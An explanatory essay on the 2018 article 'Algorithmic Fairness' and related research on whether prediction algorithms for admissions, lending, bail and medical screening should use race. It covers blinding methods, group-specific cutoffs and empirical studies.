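# Should a fair algorithm know an applicant's race? The "Algorithmic Fairness" argument of Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan

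## What does it mean to hide race from a prediction, and why is it done?

*Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) is a six-page article by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economists Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan. Colleges, employers, lenders and courts use statistical software to forecast how a person will perform or behave, and the article considers whether that software should have access to the person's race. By 2018 many researchers who worried about discrimination were working on ways to keep race out of these forecasts. *Algorithmic Fairness* argues that this can harm the groups those researchers wanted to protect, and that a decision-maker who wants a more equal result should leave the forecast alone and change how they act on it.

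### Predicting and deciding

Suppose a college has 200 places and 1,000 applicants, and wants to fill the places with students who will earn good grades. It has to choose some people from a larger pool based on an outcome that nobody can yet observe. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2019) call this a screening decision in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. Hiring, lending and a judge's choice of which defendants to hold in jail before trial are also screening decisions.

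The college can use its records of past students, which contain their application files (school grades, test scores, courses taken) and the grades they went on to earn in college. A training program searches for the function that best reproduces the college grades from the files, and this function is the predictor. Given a new applicant's file, it returns a number, such as an expected grade average of 3.2. The predictor is race-aware if it receives the applicant's race with the rest of the file, and race-blind if it doesn't.

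Once the college has predicted each applicant's grade average, it still has to choose a cutoff, the predicted average above which it offers a place. It could use one cutoff for everyone, lowered until 200 applicants clear it, or set a different cutoff for each group, for instance 3.3 for white applicants and 3.1 for black applicants. Moving a cutoff changes who gets in but not anyone's predicted average.

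Race can therefore enter at two points, the prediction and the admission cutoff, and a college may allow it at one and bar it at the other. It might train a race-blind predictor and then apply different cutoffs to different racial groups, or train a race-aware predictor and apply the same cutoff to everyone. People easily confuse these two uses of race, and the 2018 article's argument depends on distinguishing them.

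### Three ways to blind a predictor

Blinding here means any method meant to stop a predictor from using race. The simplest is to delete race from the data. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool, to score defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing a new crime. It draws on more than 100 factors, including age, sex and criminal history. Race is not an input, according to Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*.

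Deleting race from a file leaves traces of it in the other data. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) called deletion "fairness through blindness" and explained that it fails when the remaining entries together reveal the missing one, a problem they called redundant encoding. In their example, removing a man's stated sex and his stated interest in men or women from his Facebook data hardly hides whether he is gay, because the stated preferences of his male friends are a good guide. In a segregated city, a home address can similarly reveal race, and banks once exploited this by refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, a practice called redlining. This substitution can happen without anyone intending it, because the training program will use whatever combination of entries helps to reproduce the recorded outcomes.

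A more thorough approach is to adjust the other inputs until they no longer reveal race. One technique, which its inventors call repair, replaces each person's value with a rank within their own group. If a test score of 1300 puts a black applicant ahead of 90% of black applicants, and a score of 1400 puts a white applicant ahead of 90% of white applicants, both receive the same repaired score. Repair preserves the order of applicants within each group, and the repaired score by itself doesn't reveal race. However, the college must know every applicant's race to compute it. Other researchers try to remove proxies, meaning inputs that stand in for race. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that proxies are hard to define, because nearly every input in common use correlates with race to some degree, and some, such as education in hiring, look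 like legitimate grounds for a decision.

It is also possible to leave the inputs as they are and intervene in the training. Ordinary training looks for the rule with the smallest error. A designer can add a penalty for racial gaps, so that the program minimises something like

λ × (average error) + (1 − λ) × (gap between the groups' selection rates),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, list several measures of this form. Imagine that one candidate rule gets 10% of cases wrong and selects the two groups at rates 20 percentage points apart, while another gets 14% wrong and has a gap of only 4 points. With λ at 1, only errors count and the more accurate rule wins. With λ at 0.5 the more accurate rule scores 0.15 and its rival 0.09, so the program settles on the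 rival. The switch comes at λ = 0.8. It stretches the word a little to call this blinding, since the program needs race to measure the gap, but the purpose is similar: to stop differences between racial groups from passing through the predictor into the results.

### The case for blinding

The case for hiding race starts with the training data, which come from records made by people, some of whom discriminated. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of arrests. Black and white Americans who commit the same offence often face different rates of arrest and conviction, particularly for minor crimes such as drug use, so a predictor of future arrests can overstate the risk that black defendants pose. A college's files are biased in a similar way if teachers write less favourable letters of recommendation for their black pupils. A supporter of blinding would say that if race is added to such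 data, training may turn past unfairness into a lower forecast for every black applicant.

Even with clean data, many people would object to using race in a prediction. They believe nobody should receive a worse forecast because of a trait that they did not choose and that they share with millions of strangers, however accurate the group average is. American discrimination law follows a similar principle in many settings. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of an employer with convincing statistics showing that women leave the workforce more often than men. The employer is still not allowed to mark women down for it.

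That employer would be engaging in what the law calls disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. The Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution forbids public bodies from doing this, and civil rights statutes extend the ban to private employers, among others. Disparate impact, by contrast, is disproportionate harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. Only some statutes cover it, chiefly in employment and housing. The standard case is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), about a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion. The requirement shut out most black employees and had little to do with job performance, so the Supreme Court held it unlawful regardless of the company's intent. The company could have kept the rule if the diploma had been necessary for the work.

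Deleting race is the obvious precaution against a charge of disparate treatment. By itself, it does not protect against a charge of disparate impact, since the diploma rule did not mention race either. Adjusting inputs and penalizing gaps between groups address disparate impact, but both require using people's race, which again raises the risk of a disparate treatment charge. Dwork and colleagues give a similar warning about their own method, noting that in some jurisdictions it is illegal, for tasks such as hiring, even to weight an attribute differently for different groups.

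### The setting in 2018

Much of the public concern about this came from a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. It obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and compared the scores with whether those people reoffended. COMPAS did not use race as an input, but among defendants who did not reoffend, it had labelled black defendants as risky more than twice as often as white ones. The developers of COMPAS replied that these error rates were a flawed measure, and that a high-risk label proved right about equally often for both races. The scores did mean much the same thing for both races. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that, among defendants with a score of seven, 60% of the white and 61% of the black defendants reoffended. This property is called calibration, meaning that among people given the same predicted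 risk, the observed rate matches the prediction.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a score generally cannot meet the demands of both camps. A score that is calibrated within each group can also give future reoffenders the same average score in both groups, and non-reoffenders the same average score in both groups, only if prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at equal rates. The proof applies to human judges as much as to software.

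Most of the people working on such problems were computer scientists, whose field is about designing algorithms. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, later suggested that this is perhaps why the literature had looked for fairness in the design of the algorithm. "Algorithmic Fairness" approached the question from economics and appeared in AEA Papers and Proceedings in May 2018, among papers on big data in economic research. Its abstract states the thesis: "A preference for fairness should not change the choice of estimator." An estimator is the procedure that produces a predictor from data. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan prove, in a simple model, that someone who cares about equity should want the same predictor, with race included, as someone who cares only about performance, and should pursue equity through group-specific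 cutoffs. They also give an example from college admissions.

### What the article took from earlier work

Kleinberg and colleagues called their main result "exceedingly simple, yet often overlooked" and presented the article as collecting and building on existing insights. Several of its parts appear in earlier papers.

Ignoring group membership can cause mistakes about the minority itself. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork and colleagues imagined a minority whose most talented students go into science and engineering and whose less talented students go into finance, while the rest of the population does the reverse. A recruiter who does not know this and looks for economics graduates will pick the less talented members of the minority. Hiring both groups at equal rates would not change which members of the minority the recruiter prefers.

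In a 2017 paper on decoupled classifiers, Dwork and colleagues proposed training a separate predictor for each group. Their extreme example is a characteristic that perfectly predicts success in the majority and failure in the minority. The most accurate single rule that ignores group membership gets every member of the majority right and every member of the minority wrong. Adding group membership to a simple linear formula does not solve the problem, because the formula still gives the characteristic the same weight for everybody, and no such formula can do better than a coin toss on both groups at once. Using a separate formula for each group eliminates the mistakes. The order of steps in their method also matters for later work. For each group, the designer first finds an accurate rule for each possible number of people selected, and then considers fairness when deciding how many to select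 from each group.

In their study of bail, Corbett-Davies and colleagues similarly separated estimating risk from choosing cutoffs. They asked how a court could detain equal shares of black and white defendants with the least harm to public safety, and proved that it should rank everyone by the same estimate of risk and apply race-specific cutoffs. It might, for example, detain white defendants who score above 4 and black defendants who score above 6. Once the court has settled what share of each group to detain, it prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest members of that group, and the ranking within the group does not depend on the share. They treated the different cutoffs as a sacrifice of public safety. With 30% of defendants detained, they estimated that equal detention rates in Broward County would mean 9% more violent crime by released defendants than a single cutoff would.

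Economists who study affirmative action had meanwhile been asking what happens when a policy has to favour a group without mentioning it. In the working paper *Valuing Identity* (2010), Fryer and Loury distinguished "sighted" policies, which can treat people differently by group, from "blind" ones, which reward some other trait that is more common in the favoured group. Separate admission standards are sighted, while automatic admission for the top tenth of every high-school class is blind, though its adopters may have the same goal. The published version, *Valuing Diversity* (2013), shows that the most efficient policy depends on whether the planner may act on group identity. A planner who may do so should give the disadvantaged group preferred access to places and offer no direct help with acquiring skills. Otherwise, it is sometimes best to subsidise skills for everyone. This is the case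 when the disadvantaged group makes up a larger share of the people on the verge of acquiring skills than of the people on the verge of winning a place.

Fryer and Loury took the wish for diversity as given and looked for the most efficient way to satisfy it. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan applied the same approach to machine learning. They assumed a college that wants more minority students and asked which predictor it would choose.

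## Why would a planner who wants equity keep race in the prediction?

### Two planners and one ranking

Kleinberg and colleagues compare two people who might run a college's admissions office. Economists call such a decision-maker a planner. Each has K places to fill and a predictor of college grades. The efficient planner cares only about how well the admitted class will perform. If S stands for the class and φ(S) for the value of its predicted performance, the efficient planner chooses the S that makes φ(S) as large as possible. The equitable planner also wants minority students in the class, and maximises

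φ(S) + γ(S),

where γ(S) rises with the number of minority students in S. The model leaves open how steeply it rises, so it covers a planner with a mild preference for diversity as well as one who would give up a lot of performance for it.

The model also requires φ to be compatible with the predictor. If two classes of the same size are each ranked by predicted grade, and one has at least as high a prediction at every rank, φ must give that class at least as high a value. For example, a class with predicted averages of 3.6, 3.2 and 3.0 can't have a lower value than one with 3.5, 3.2 and 2.8. Most academic goals, such as a high average or a small number of students who are likely to struggle, meet this requirement. A planner who wanted a mixture of strong and weak students, perhaps so that they could teach one another, would violate it.

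Under these conditions, the equitable planner can always admit the best possible class by dividing the K places into K₀ for the majority and K₁ for the minority, then filling each share with that group's highest-ranked applicants (Theorem 1). Both the equitable and the efficient planner rank applicants with the same predictor.

To prove this, suppose a class of 200 has the highest possible φ + γ, with 170 majority students and 30 minority students. We can replace them with the 170 majority applicants and the 30 minority applicants who have the highest predictions in their groups. The class still has 30 minority students, so γ is unchanged. Every position in the line-up has a prediction at least as high as before, so φ can't have fallen. The new class therefore also has the highest possible φ + γ. The same steps work for any other numbers.

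A preference for equity therefore affects only the split of places between the groups. A planner who cares more about diversity will choose a larger K₁, and so a lower cutoff for minority applicants, but has no reason to rank applicants differently within either group. The efficient planner is the special case in which γ is zero, and needs only one cutoff.

The proof works for any predictor that φ is compatible with, even a race-blind one. So the case for including race also assumes that both planners want the most accurate prediction available and that, with enough data, an extra input can't make the best prediction worse. The theorem also requires γ to depend only on the number of minority students admitted. A planner who particularly wanted minority students from poor families might not choose the 30 with the highest predicted grades.

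### When does race change the order?

A planner who can set group-specific cutoffs needs the predictor only to rank people within each group. Adding race helps this planner only if it changes that ranking.

Often, knowing race won't help the planner. Suppose that minority students earn grades 0.3 points lower than majority students with the same application file, whatever the file contains (a level difference). A race-aware predictor subtracts 0.3 from every minority applicant's prediction, which doesn't change their order. If the two groups' files look alike overall, a race-blind predictor spreads the gap evenly over everyone. With a minority share of 10%, it subtracts 0.03 from each prediction, which doesn't change the order either. Both predictors therefore pick the same 30 minority applicants as the best 30, and knowing race cannot improve the mix of diversity and performance that the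 college can attain.

This also partly weakens the worry that a race-aware predictor will turn past unfairness into a lower forecast for every black applicant. The penalty has no effect on who gets in if the college can lower the cutoff for black applicants by the same 0.3 points, but some of them will lose their places if the college must use one cutoff for everyone.

Re-ranking is different, because no cutoff can reverse it. Take a predictor that adds up a test score T and school grades G, each multiplied by a weight. When two applicants from the same group differ by ΔT and ΔG, their order depends on whether

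(weight on T) × ΔT + (weight on G) × ΔG

is positive or negative. Doubling both weights doesn't affect the sign, but changing one relative to the other can. Re-ranking therefore needs at least two inputs whose relative weights differ between the groups. With a single input that points the same way in both groups, a higher value always means a better prediction, even if a point is worth much more in one group. The exception is an input that predicts success in one group and failure in the other, as in the extreme example by Dwork and colleagues.

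Suppose that T and G both run from 0 to 10 and have the same spread in both groups. For the majority, who make up 90% of students, the expected grade average is 2 + 0.12T + 0.04G. For the minority it is 2 + 0.04T + 0.12G, so school grades matter three times as much as the test instead of a third as much. A race-blind predictor has to use one formula for everyone, and the most accurate one is the average of the two, weighted by group size:

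2 + 0.112T + 0.048G.

This is close to the majority's formula because most of the data come from the majority. Now consider two minority applicants:

| Applicant | T | G | Race-blind prediction | Race-aware prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 | 2.88 | 3.24 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 3.04 | 2.68 |

Applicant A is stronger than B by 0.56 grade points, but the race-blind predictor ranks B higher. With a minority cutoff of 3.0, the college admits B and rejects A. Lowering the cutoff to 2.85 admits both and raising it to 3.1 rejects both, but no cutoff admits only A. With the race-aware predictor, any cutoff between 2.68 and 3.24 admits only A. The college then gets a better student and has just as many minority students as before. It could also use the gain to admit more minority applicants without lowering the average performance of the class. Kleinberg and colleagues found similar re-ranking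 when they simulated admissions with the records of real students.

The two cases separate neatly only if the groups have similar files. Suppose the file in the example with a level difference of 0.3 points also includes the applicant's school district. The district has no effect on college grades, but 60% of applicants from the north district belong to the minority, compared with 10% of those from the south. A race-blind predictor will use the district as a proxy for race, subtracting 0.18 points from everyone in the north and 0.03 from everyone in the south. A minority applicant from the north then falls 0.15 points behind an equally promising one from the south, so a level difference has led to re-ranking. A race-aware predictor would subtract 0.3 from both and keep them tied. The college could also drop the district, but in practice many inputs that correlate with race carry useful information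 of their own.

In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026) analyse this effect for linear predictors. When the data lack something that matters for the outcome, inputs that correlate with it act as proxies. The researchers trained a model on 1,112 applications to a master's program, without stated gender, to predict the scores that admissions officers had given on a scale from 4 to 20. When they rewrote applications so that the applicant appeared to be a man instead of a woman, the predicted score fell by 0.67 points on average. A model with a broader set of inputs showed almost no gap. They suggest that the original model had no information about some quality that the officers valued and that was more common among women, so it used signs of gender as a proxy.

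### Biased inputs

The relative weights of the inputs can differ between groups because some of the inputs are biased. The form of the bias determines whether a separate cutoff for each group is enough to correct for it.

If coaching for an admission test adds 10 points to every majority applicant's score and no minority applicant is coached, a college that relies on the test alone can lower the minority cutoff by 10 points, because the order within each group is already right. But if only some majority applicants pay for coaching, a high score is less informative about a majority applicant because it may reflect the coaching, while school grades remain as informative as before. The predictor should then give the test less weight relative to grades for majority applicants than for minority applicants. A race-blind predictor has to use one compromise weighting for everyone, so it will misorder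 people in both groups.

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg and colleagues describe a firm that predicts future sales from past sales and managers' ratings. The ratings are informative about men, but the managers give every woman the lowest possible rating. A predictor without gender as an input will count a low rating against everyone and underestimate the women's sales. If gender is included, the predictor can learn to ignore the women's ratings. This is a good argument that including gender improves accuracy, but in this example a lower cutoff for women would also work. The ratings reduce every woman's predicted sales by the same amount, so the women are still ranked correctly by their past sales.

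If managers instead rated women by how much they liked them, the predictor could rank the women in the wrong order. Suppose one woman sold $100,000 last year and has a rating of 1, and another sold $90,000 and has a rating of 4. If the predictor adds $5,000 per rating point, it predicts $105,000 for the first and $110,000 for the second, so the weaker saleswoman ranks higher. A lower cutoff for women would not correct this ranking.

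The same article describes a hypothetical city where black and white residents commit crimes at the same rate, but half of all arrests of black residents are false. A court wants to predict who will fail to appear for a hearing. An earlier arrest is weaker evidence against a black defendant than against a white one, but a race-blind predictor has to count them equally, so it overstates the risk for black defendants. If earlier arrests are the only input, the predictor still ranks defendants correctly within each group, and the court can require more arrests before it detains a black defendant. If the predictor also uses past missed hearings, it has to weigh them against arrests, and it may wrongly rank a black defendant with many arrests and no missed hearings as riskier than a black defendant with few arrests who often fails to appear.

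Race may also be too coarse to correct the bias. Kleinberg and colleagues compare two college applicants with SAT scores of 1,100, one from a Chicago suburb with a median family income of $145,000 and the other from a city neighbourhood where the median is below $20,000. They argue that the second applicant had to overcome much more to get the same score. A cutoff based on race would treat black applicants from both places alike. To distinguish between them, the predictor also needs data on their circumstances, which Kleinberg and colleagues assume it has in this example.

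### Biased outcomes

The argument so far assumes that the recorded outcome is the one the planner cares about. But a college may want its students to learn and have only their grades to measure it by. The 2018 argument still works if applicants with higher predicted grades also have higher expected learning. This has to be true only within each group, because the proof swaps people only within groups. If professors mark all minority students down by the same amount, the college can still find the best minority applicants and correct for the harsh marking with a lower cutoff. But if professors mark down only the most outspoken minority students, the college can't tell which minority applicants are best, and a lower cutoff won't fix that.

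Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, drop the requirement that the two outcomes move together. Their planner controls both the predictor and the decision, unlike the regulator of private firms whom they consider in the second half of the paper. They also express equity differently. Instead of counting minority students, the planner gives each group g a welfare weight ψ_g and maximises

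Σ ψ_g × θ*(g, w) × t(g, w) × P(g, w).

Here w is a person's other characteristics, θ*(g, w) is the average true outcome among people of type (g, w), t(g, w) is their chance of admission, and P(g, w) is their share of the population. The sum runs over all types. A planner who puts a higher weight on the disadvantaged group values the same performance more when it comes from a member of that group.

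The planner cannot observe the true outcome, θ*, and has to estimate it from the measured outcomes. Proposition 1 shows that the best policy is to rank people by their expected true outcome, given everything in the data, and admit those above a cutoff for their group. Each group's cutoff is a common value divided by the group's weight. If the common value is 3.0 and the weights are 1 for the majority and 1.25 for the minority, the cutoffs are 3.0 and 2.4. If the weights also depend on family income, for example, so do the cutoffs.

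Under Proposition 2, the planner should discard the data only if they believe the measured outcome carries no information about the true one. Biased performance reviews are therefore still worth using if they contain any signal. Even a measure that tends to fall when the true outcome rises is useful if the planner knows about this relationship. Under Proposition 3, a planner with a very large dataset should train an accurate predictor of the measured outcome, then convert its predictions into predictions of the true outcome. Rambachan and colleagues call the combined result "equity irrelevance" because the welfare weights change the cutoffs but not the predictor.

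The conversion in Proposition 3 depends on what the planner believed about the two outcomes before seeing the data. Because the data don't include the true outcome, more records of the same kind cannot correct a mistaken belief. The planner has to know from another source how much harsher the marking is, and for whom. The results also assume that the training data are a random sample of the population. This allows for a minority with few records, whose predictions will be noisier, but not for records that reflect earlier discrimination in who was selected. In their article with Sunstein, Kleinberg and colleagues describe a manager who feels threatened by able women and so hires only women who interviewed badly. The firm's data then understate how well female applicants would do.

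### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programs that give extra care to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product with the records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The software did not use race as an input. It predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year, which the health systems treated as a guide to how much care the patient needed. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost automatically qualified for the program.

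The algorithm's forecasts of cost were nearly calibrated for both races. At the median score, black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of cost would understate how ill black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower cost, including poorer access to care, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them.

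Adding race would not have solved this, because it could only have improved the forecast of cost. Group-specific cutoffs would have helped. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker black patients below it until black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. This resembles lowering the cutoff for black patients and raising it for white patients. In the simulation, the black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

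They then trained new predictors on different outcomes, still without race. Black patients made up 14.1% of those above the 97th percentile when the predictor was trained on cost, and 26.7% when it was trained on the number of active chronic conditions. The selected patients' share of all such conditions also rose by about 40%, from 10.5% to 14.8%. The change in racial mix involved only about one place in eight, so it could explain the whole increase only if each newcomer were several times as ill as the average patient selected. Most of the gain must have come from finding sicker patients within each race, which a cutoff on predicted cost could not have done. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. In a trial with the researchers, predicting an outcome that combined health with cost reduced the bias by 84%.

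These findings fit the 2020 theory, though they also show how much a planner must know to apply it. A planner who knew how cost relates to illness in each group could have used race and cost to estimate illness. Obermeyer and colleagues could measure that relation only because they had health records as well as bills, and anyone with such records can predict illness directly. Rambachan and colleagues cite the case as a disagreement about what to predict, since the provider cared about cost, but they assume in their own model that everyone agrees on which outcome matters.

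Without a reliable conversion, extra inputs can do harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, consider using a prediction of arrests as a forecast of crime. If two people have the same arrest record but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person probably committed fewer offences, and so may be less likely to offend again, but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood as an input then improves the forecast of arrests but worsens the forecast of crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general result for predictors that are linear in the added input. If, among people who are alike on the other inputs, the added input correlates positively with either the measured or the true outcome and negatively with the other, leaving it out predicts the true outcome at least as accurately as including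 it. More information generally helps if the measured outcome differs from the true one only by random noise.

Race could play the same role as the neighbourhood if the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct. If this bias raises every black defendant's predicted risk by the same amount, a higher cutoff for detaining black defendants cancels the increase. If it changes how much the other inputs count relative to each other, adding race re-ranks black defendants by their chance of arrest, and the new ranking may be a worse guide to who will commit a crime.

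## What happens when race is removed from real prediction models?

### A simulated college

Kleinberg and colleagues tested their argument on data from a US Department of Education survey that followed a nationally representative sample of Americans from eighth grade in 1988 until their mid-twenties. The researchers took the 4,274 white and 469 black participants who had attended a four-year college, and used their high-school records to predict which of them would have a college grade average below 2.75. The actual share below that threshold was 18% for white students and 31% for black students. The public version of the data has no SAT or ACT scores, but it has course grades and scores on the survey's own tests in four subjects.

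Kleinberg and colleagues compared three linear predictors: one race-blind, one race-aware, and one with inputs adjusted so that black and white students had the same average on each. The simulated college admitted half of the students, ranking black and white students on separate lists and choosing how many to admit from each. With every predictor, admitting more black students meant admitting more students with low grades, but the trade-off differed. If 14% of the class had low grades, black students made up 7% of the class with the race-blind predictor, 11% with adjusted inputs and 19% with the race-aware predictor. From this simulation, they concluded in 2018 that including race can increase both equity and efficiency.

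To explain the gain, they sorted the black students into ten equal groups by predicted risk of low grades, once with the blind predictor and once with the aware one. They plotted the two sortings against each other in a heat map, where the shading of each square shows the share of students in it. If the two predictors had ranked the students alike, every student would be on the diagonal. But the aware predictor put some students in the safest tenth whom the blind predictor had put in the second-riskiest. Kleinberg and colleagues attribute this re-ranking to high-school inputs, such as test scores, that relate to college grades differently for black and white students.

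The result for adjusted inputs lets us split the gain into two parts. In a linear predictor, subtracting each group's average from the inputs gives the same weights as adding race as a single extra term, because either step stops the inputs from acting as proxies for race. Both versions therefore rank the members of each group in the same order. So the increase from 7% to 11% comes from removing this proxy effect, and the increase from 11% to 19% must come from letting the weights on tests and grades differ by race.

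### Can better ranking explain the gain?

The 19% figure is hard to reconcile with the sample size. Half of the 4,743 students is about 2,370, and 19% of those is 450, but the data contain only 469 black students. If every student counts once, the race-aware college is admitting 96% of its black applicants, so the order in which it ranks them hardly affects which of them get in.

A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. About 143 of the 469 black students had low grades. The race-aware college rejects only 19 black applicants, so even with a perfect ranking it admits at least 124 of the 143. The race-blind college admits 166 black students. If it chose them at random, about 51 would have low grades, 73 fewer than at the race-aware college. Both classes contain the same total number of students with low grades, so the race-aware college must admit 73 fewer white students with low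 grades, and it admits 284 fewer white students overall. If the two predictors rank white students in roughly the same order, 26% of the 284 whom only the race-blind college admits must have had low grades. But the rate among all white students was only 18%, and the 284 come from around the middle of the white ranking, where the rate should be close to average.

Perhaps the blind predictor was worse than a lottery at choosing among black students, or the two predictors ranked white students very differently. A more likely explanation is that some students counted more than others, since researchers often weight survey data so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. If black students made up well over 10% of the weighted pool, the race-aware college would not be close to admitting all of them. However, Kleinberg and colleagues mention no weights when they describe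 the simulation in their article with Sunstein.

"Algorithmic Fairness" also does not mention error bands or a test on students whom the predictors had not seen in training, though it lists such a test as a necessary step in building any algorithm. Without that test, the race-aware predictor has an unfair advantage. If it fits separate weights to only 469 black students, it can pick up chance patterns in their records that would not recur among new applicants. The heat map also has little data behind it, since it spreads those students over 100 squares, an average of fewer than five per square. The simulation illustrates how using race could change the ranking of real applicants, but it is weak evidence about how much a college would gain.

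A more recent study of college grades gives less reason to include race. In *Predicting College Freshman GPA*, Sanchez (2025) compared traditional statistical models with a machine-learning model designed for fairness, and concluded that leaving out race and ethnicity introduced no notable bias and might make the predictions fairer. The best results tended to come from traditional models that used scores on the ACT, an admission test sold by the organisation that published the study. However, a predictor can do well on comparisons of fairness across groups even when it ranks people within a group in the wrong order, which is the error that matters most to a college that sets a separate cutoff for each group.

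### One cutoff for everyone

The simulated college could set a different cutoff for each group. Many institutions use a single cutoff, and when they do, adding race to their predictor can either help or hurt a minority group.

Suppose a lender's race-blind predictor assigns each of 1,000 applicants a 12% risk of default, and 12% of them would default. If 100 of them are black and 15% of those would default, the rate among the other 900 must be 11.7%. A race-aware predictor raises the forecast for the 100 by 3 points and lowers it for the 900 by a third of a point. If the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 13%, it would now refuse all 100 black applicants, whom it would have approved using the race-blind predictor. If instead their true default rate were 9% and the lender's limit were 11%, they would get loans only if the lender used the race-aware predictor.

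With a single cutoff, a group generally gains from a race-aware predictor only if the race-blind predictor underrates it, meaning that its members turn out to be better candidates than predicted. A race-blind predictor that is right on average can't underrate one group without overrating another.

There is an exception when adding race changes how people rank within the group. For example, ten minority applicants to a college might all have a race-blind prediction of 2.9, just below the cutoff of 3.0. If adding race splits them into five with 2.6 and five with 3.2, their average is still 2.9, so the blind predictor did not underrate the group, but five of them now get in.

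A race-blind predictor underrates a group if the group's members do better, on average, than other people with the same file. Whether they do depends on what is missing from the file. The group's average outcome isn't enough to tell, because the file may already account for how it differs from other groups' averages.

In medicine, removing race can hide a patient's need for care. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues predicted diabetes from age and body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height), using data on 18,000 American adults from a national health survey. They assumed that screening is worth the cost and trouble for anyone with a risk above 1.5%. Without race and ethnicity, the predictor underestimated the risk for Asian, black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. A 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI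 of 21.5 has a predicted risk of about 1.15% and so isn't screened, but close to 2% of Asian patients with that prediction have diabetes. A 40-year-old white patient with a BMI of 20.5 has a predicted risk of 1.9% and is screened unnecessarily, since the true rate for such patients is 1.3%.

Nearly 14% of all Asian patients would miss a screening they should have, and about 9% of all white patients would have one they should not. Adding race and ethnicity removed these systematic errors. White patients also benefited because they avoided unnecessary tests, and screening one patient did not prevent another from being screened. The survey combines interviews with laboratory data, so its record of who is ill should depend less on access to a doctor than do the medical bills that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. However, the predictor had only two inputs besides race and ethnicity, and adding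 race might improve predictions less if the predictor also used a fuller medical file.

Lending provides an example of the opposite effect. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined 79,251 three-year personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019. The platform approves and prices loans automatically, without using race or gender. Lenders are not allowed to collect this information for such loans, so for the researchers' audit the platform estimated borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses, and their gender from their first names.

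Loans to black borrowers earned an annual return of 7.7%, while loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. A lender that judges risk correctly should earn about the same from each group, or slightly more from riskier groups if it wants to be compensated for risk. Black borrowers and men defaulted more often but earned the platform less, which suggests that it was charging them too little for their risk.

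The platform did not share its risk scores, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same inputs. This blind predictor underestimated the default risk of black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. At any interest rate, black borrowers also defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men, so the platform's scores probably had the same faults. Coots and colleagues suggest one possible explanation: black borrowers may have fewer relatives and friends who can help them through a bad month, which financial data don't record.

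They then trained a version with race and gender, which corrected both errors. They estimate that using this predictor would lower the approval rate for black borrowers by about 3 percentage points and raise their average interest rate by 0.8 points. The approval rate for women would rise by about 1.5 points. The same change can therefore hurt one protected group and help another, although US law forbids lenders to use such a predictor.

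Knowing borrowers' race and gender would barely improve the platform's ability to tell good borrowers from bad. Researchers often measure this ability by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen borrower who defaults has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. A coin toss would score 0.5. The AUC was 0.665 without race and gender and 0.667 with them, and the margins of error overlap almost completely. These results fit a level difference, in which case a lender with group-specific cutoffs would gain little from adding race to its model. But they don't rule out that adding race would change how the model ranks black borrowers against each other. Black borrowers took out only 10% of the loans, so pairs in which both borrowers are black make up about 1% of all pairs, and even a much better ranking within the group would hardly change the overall AUC.

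Colleges that add race to a forecast of academic success could produce the same effect as the lender. The American Educational Research Association's *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased* quotes researchers who warn that such models could lead colleges to deny admission to minority applicants if earlier students of the same race did less well.

### Predictors trained on an institution's own choices

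Some models predict what an institution will decide about a person instead of how that person will do. Removing race from such a model can have a large effect, but that effect is little evidence for or against the 2018 argument.

Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support*, used 59,833 applications to a selective, engineering-focused American university. They trained a predictor on three years of applications and used it to rank the fourth year's, so that admissions staff could read the most promising fifth first. With race among the inputs, 53% of this top fifth came from under-represented minorities, a category that includes black, Hispanic and Native American applicants. Without race, the share fell to 20%. Removing applicants' intended majors instead of race left it at 52%. The top fifth chosen without race was not meaningfully stronger academically,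 judging by test scores and by how many of its members the university had admitted or waitlisted.

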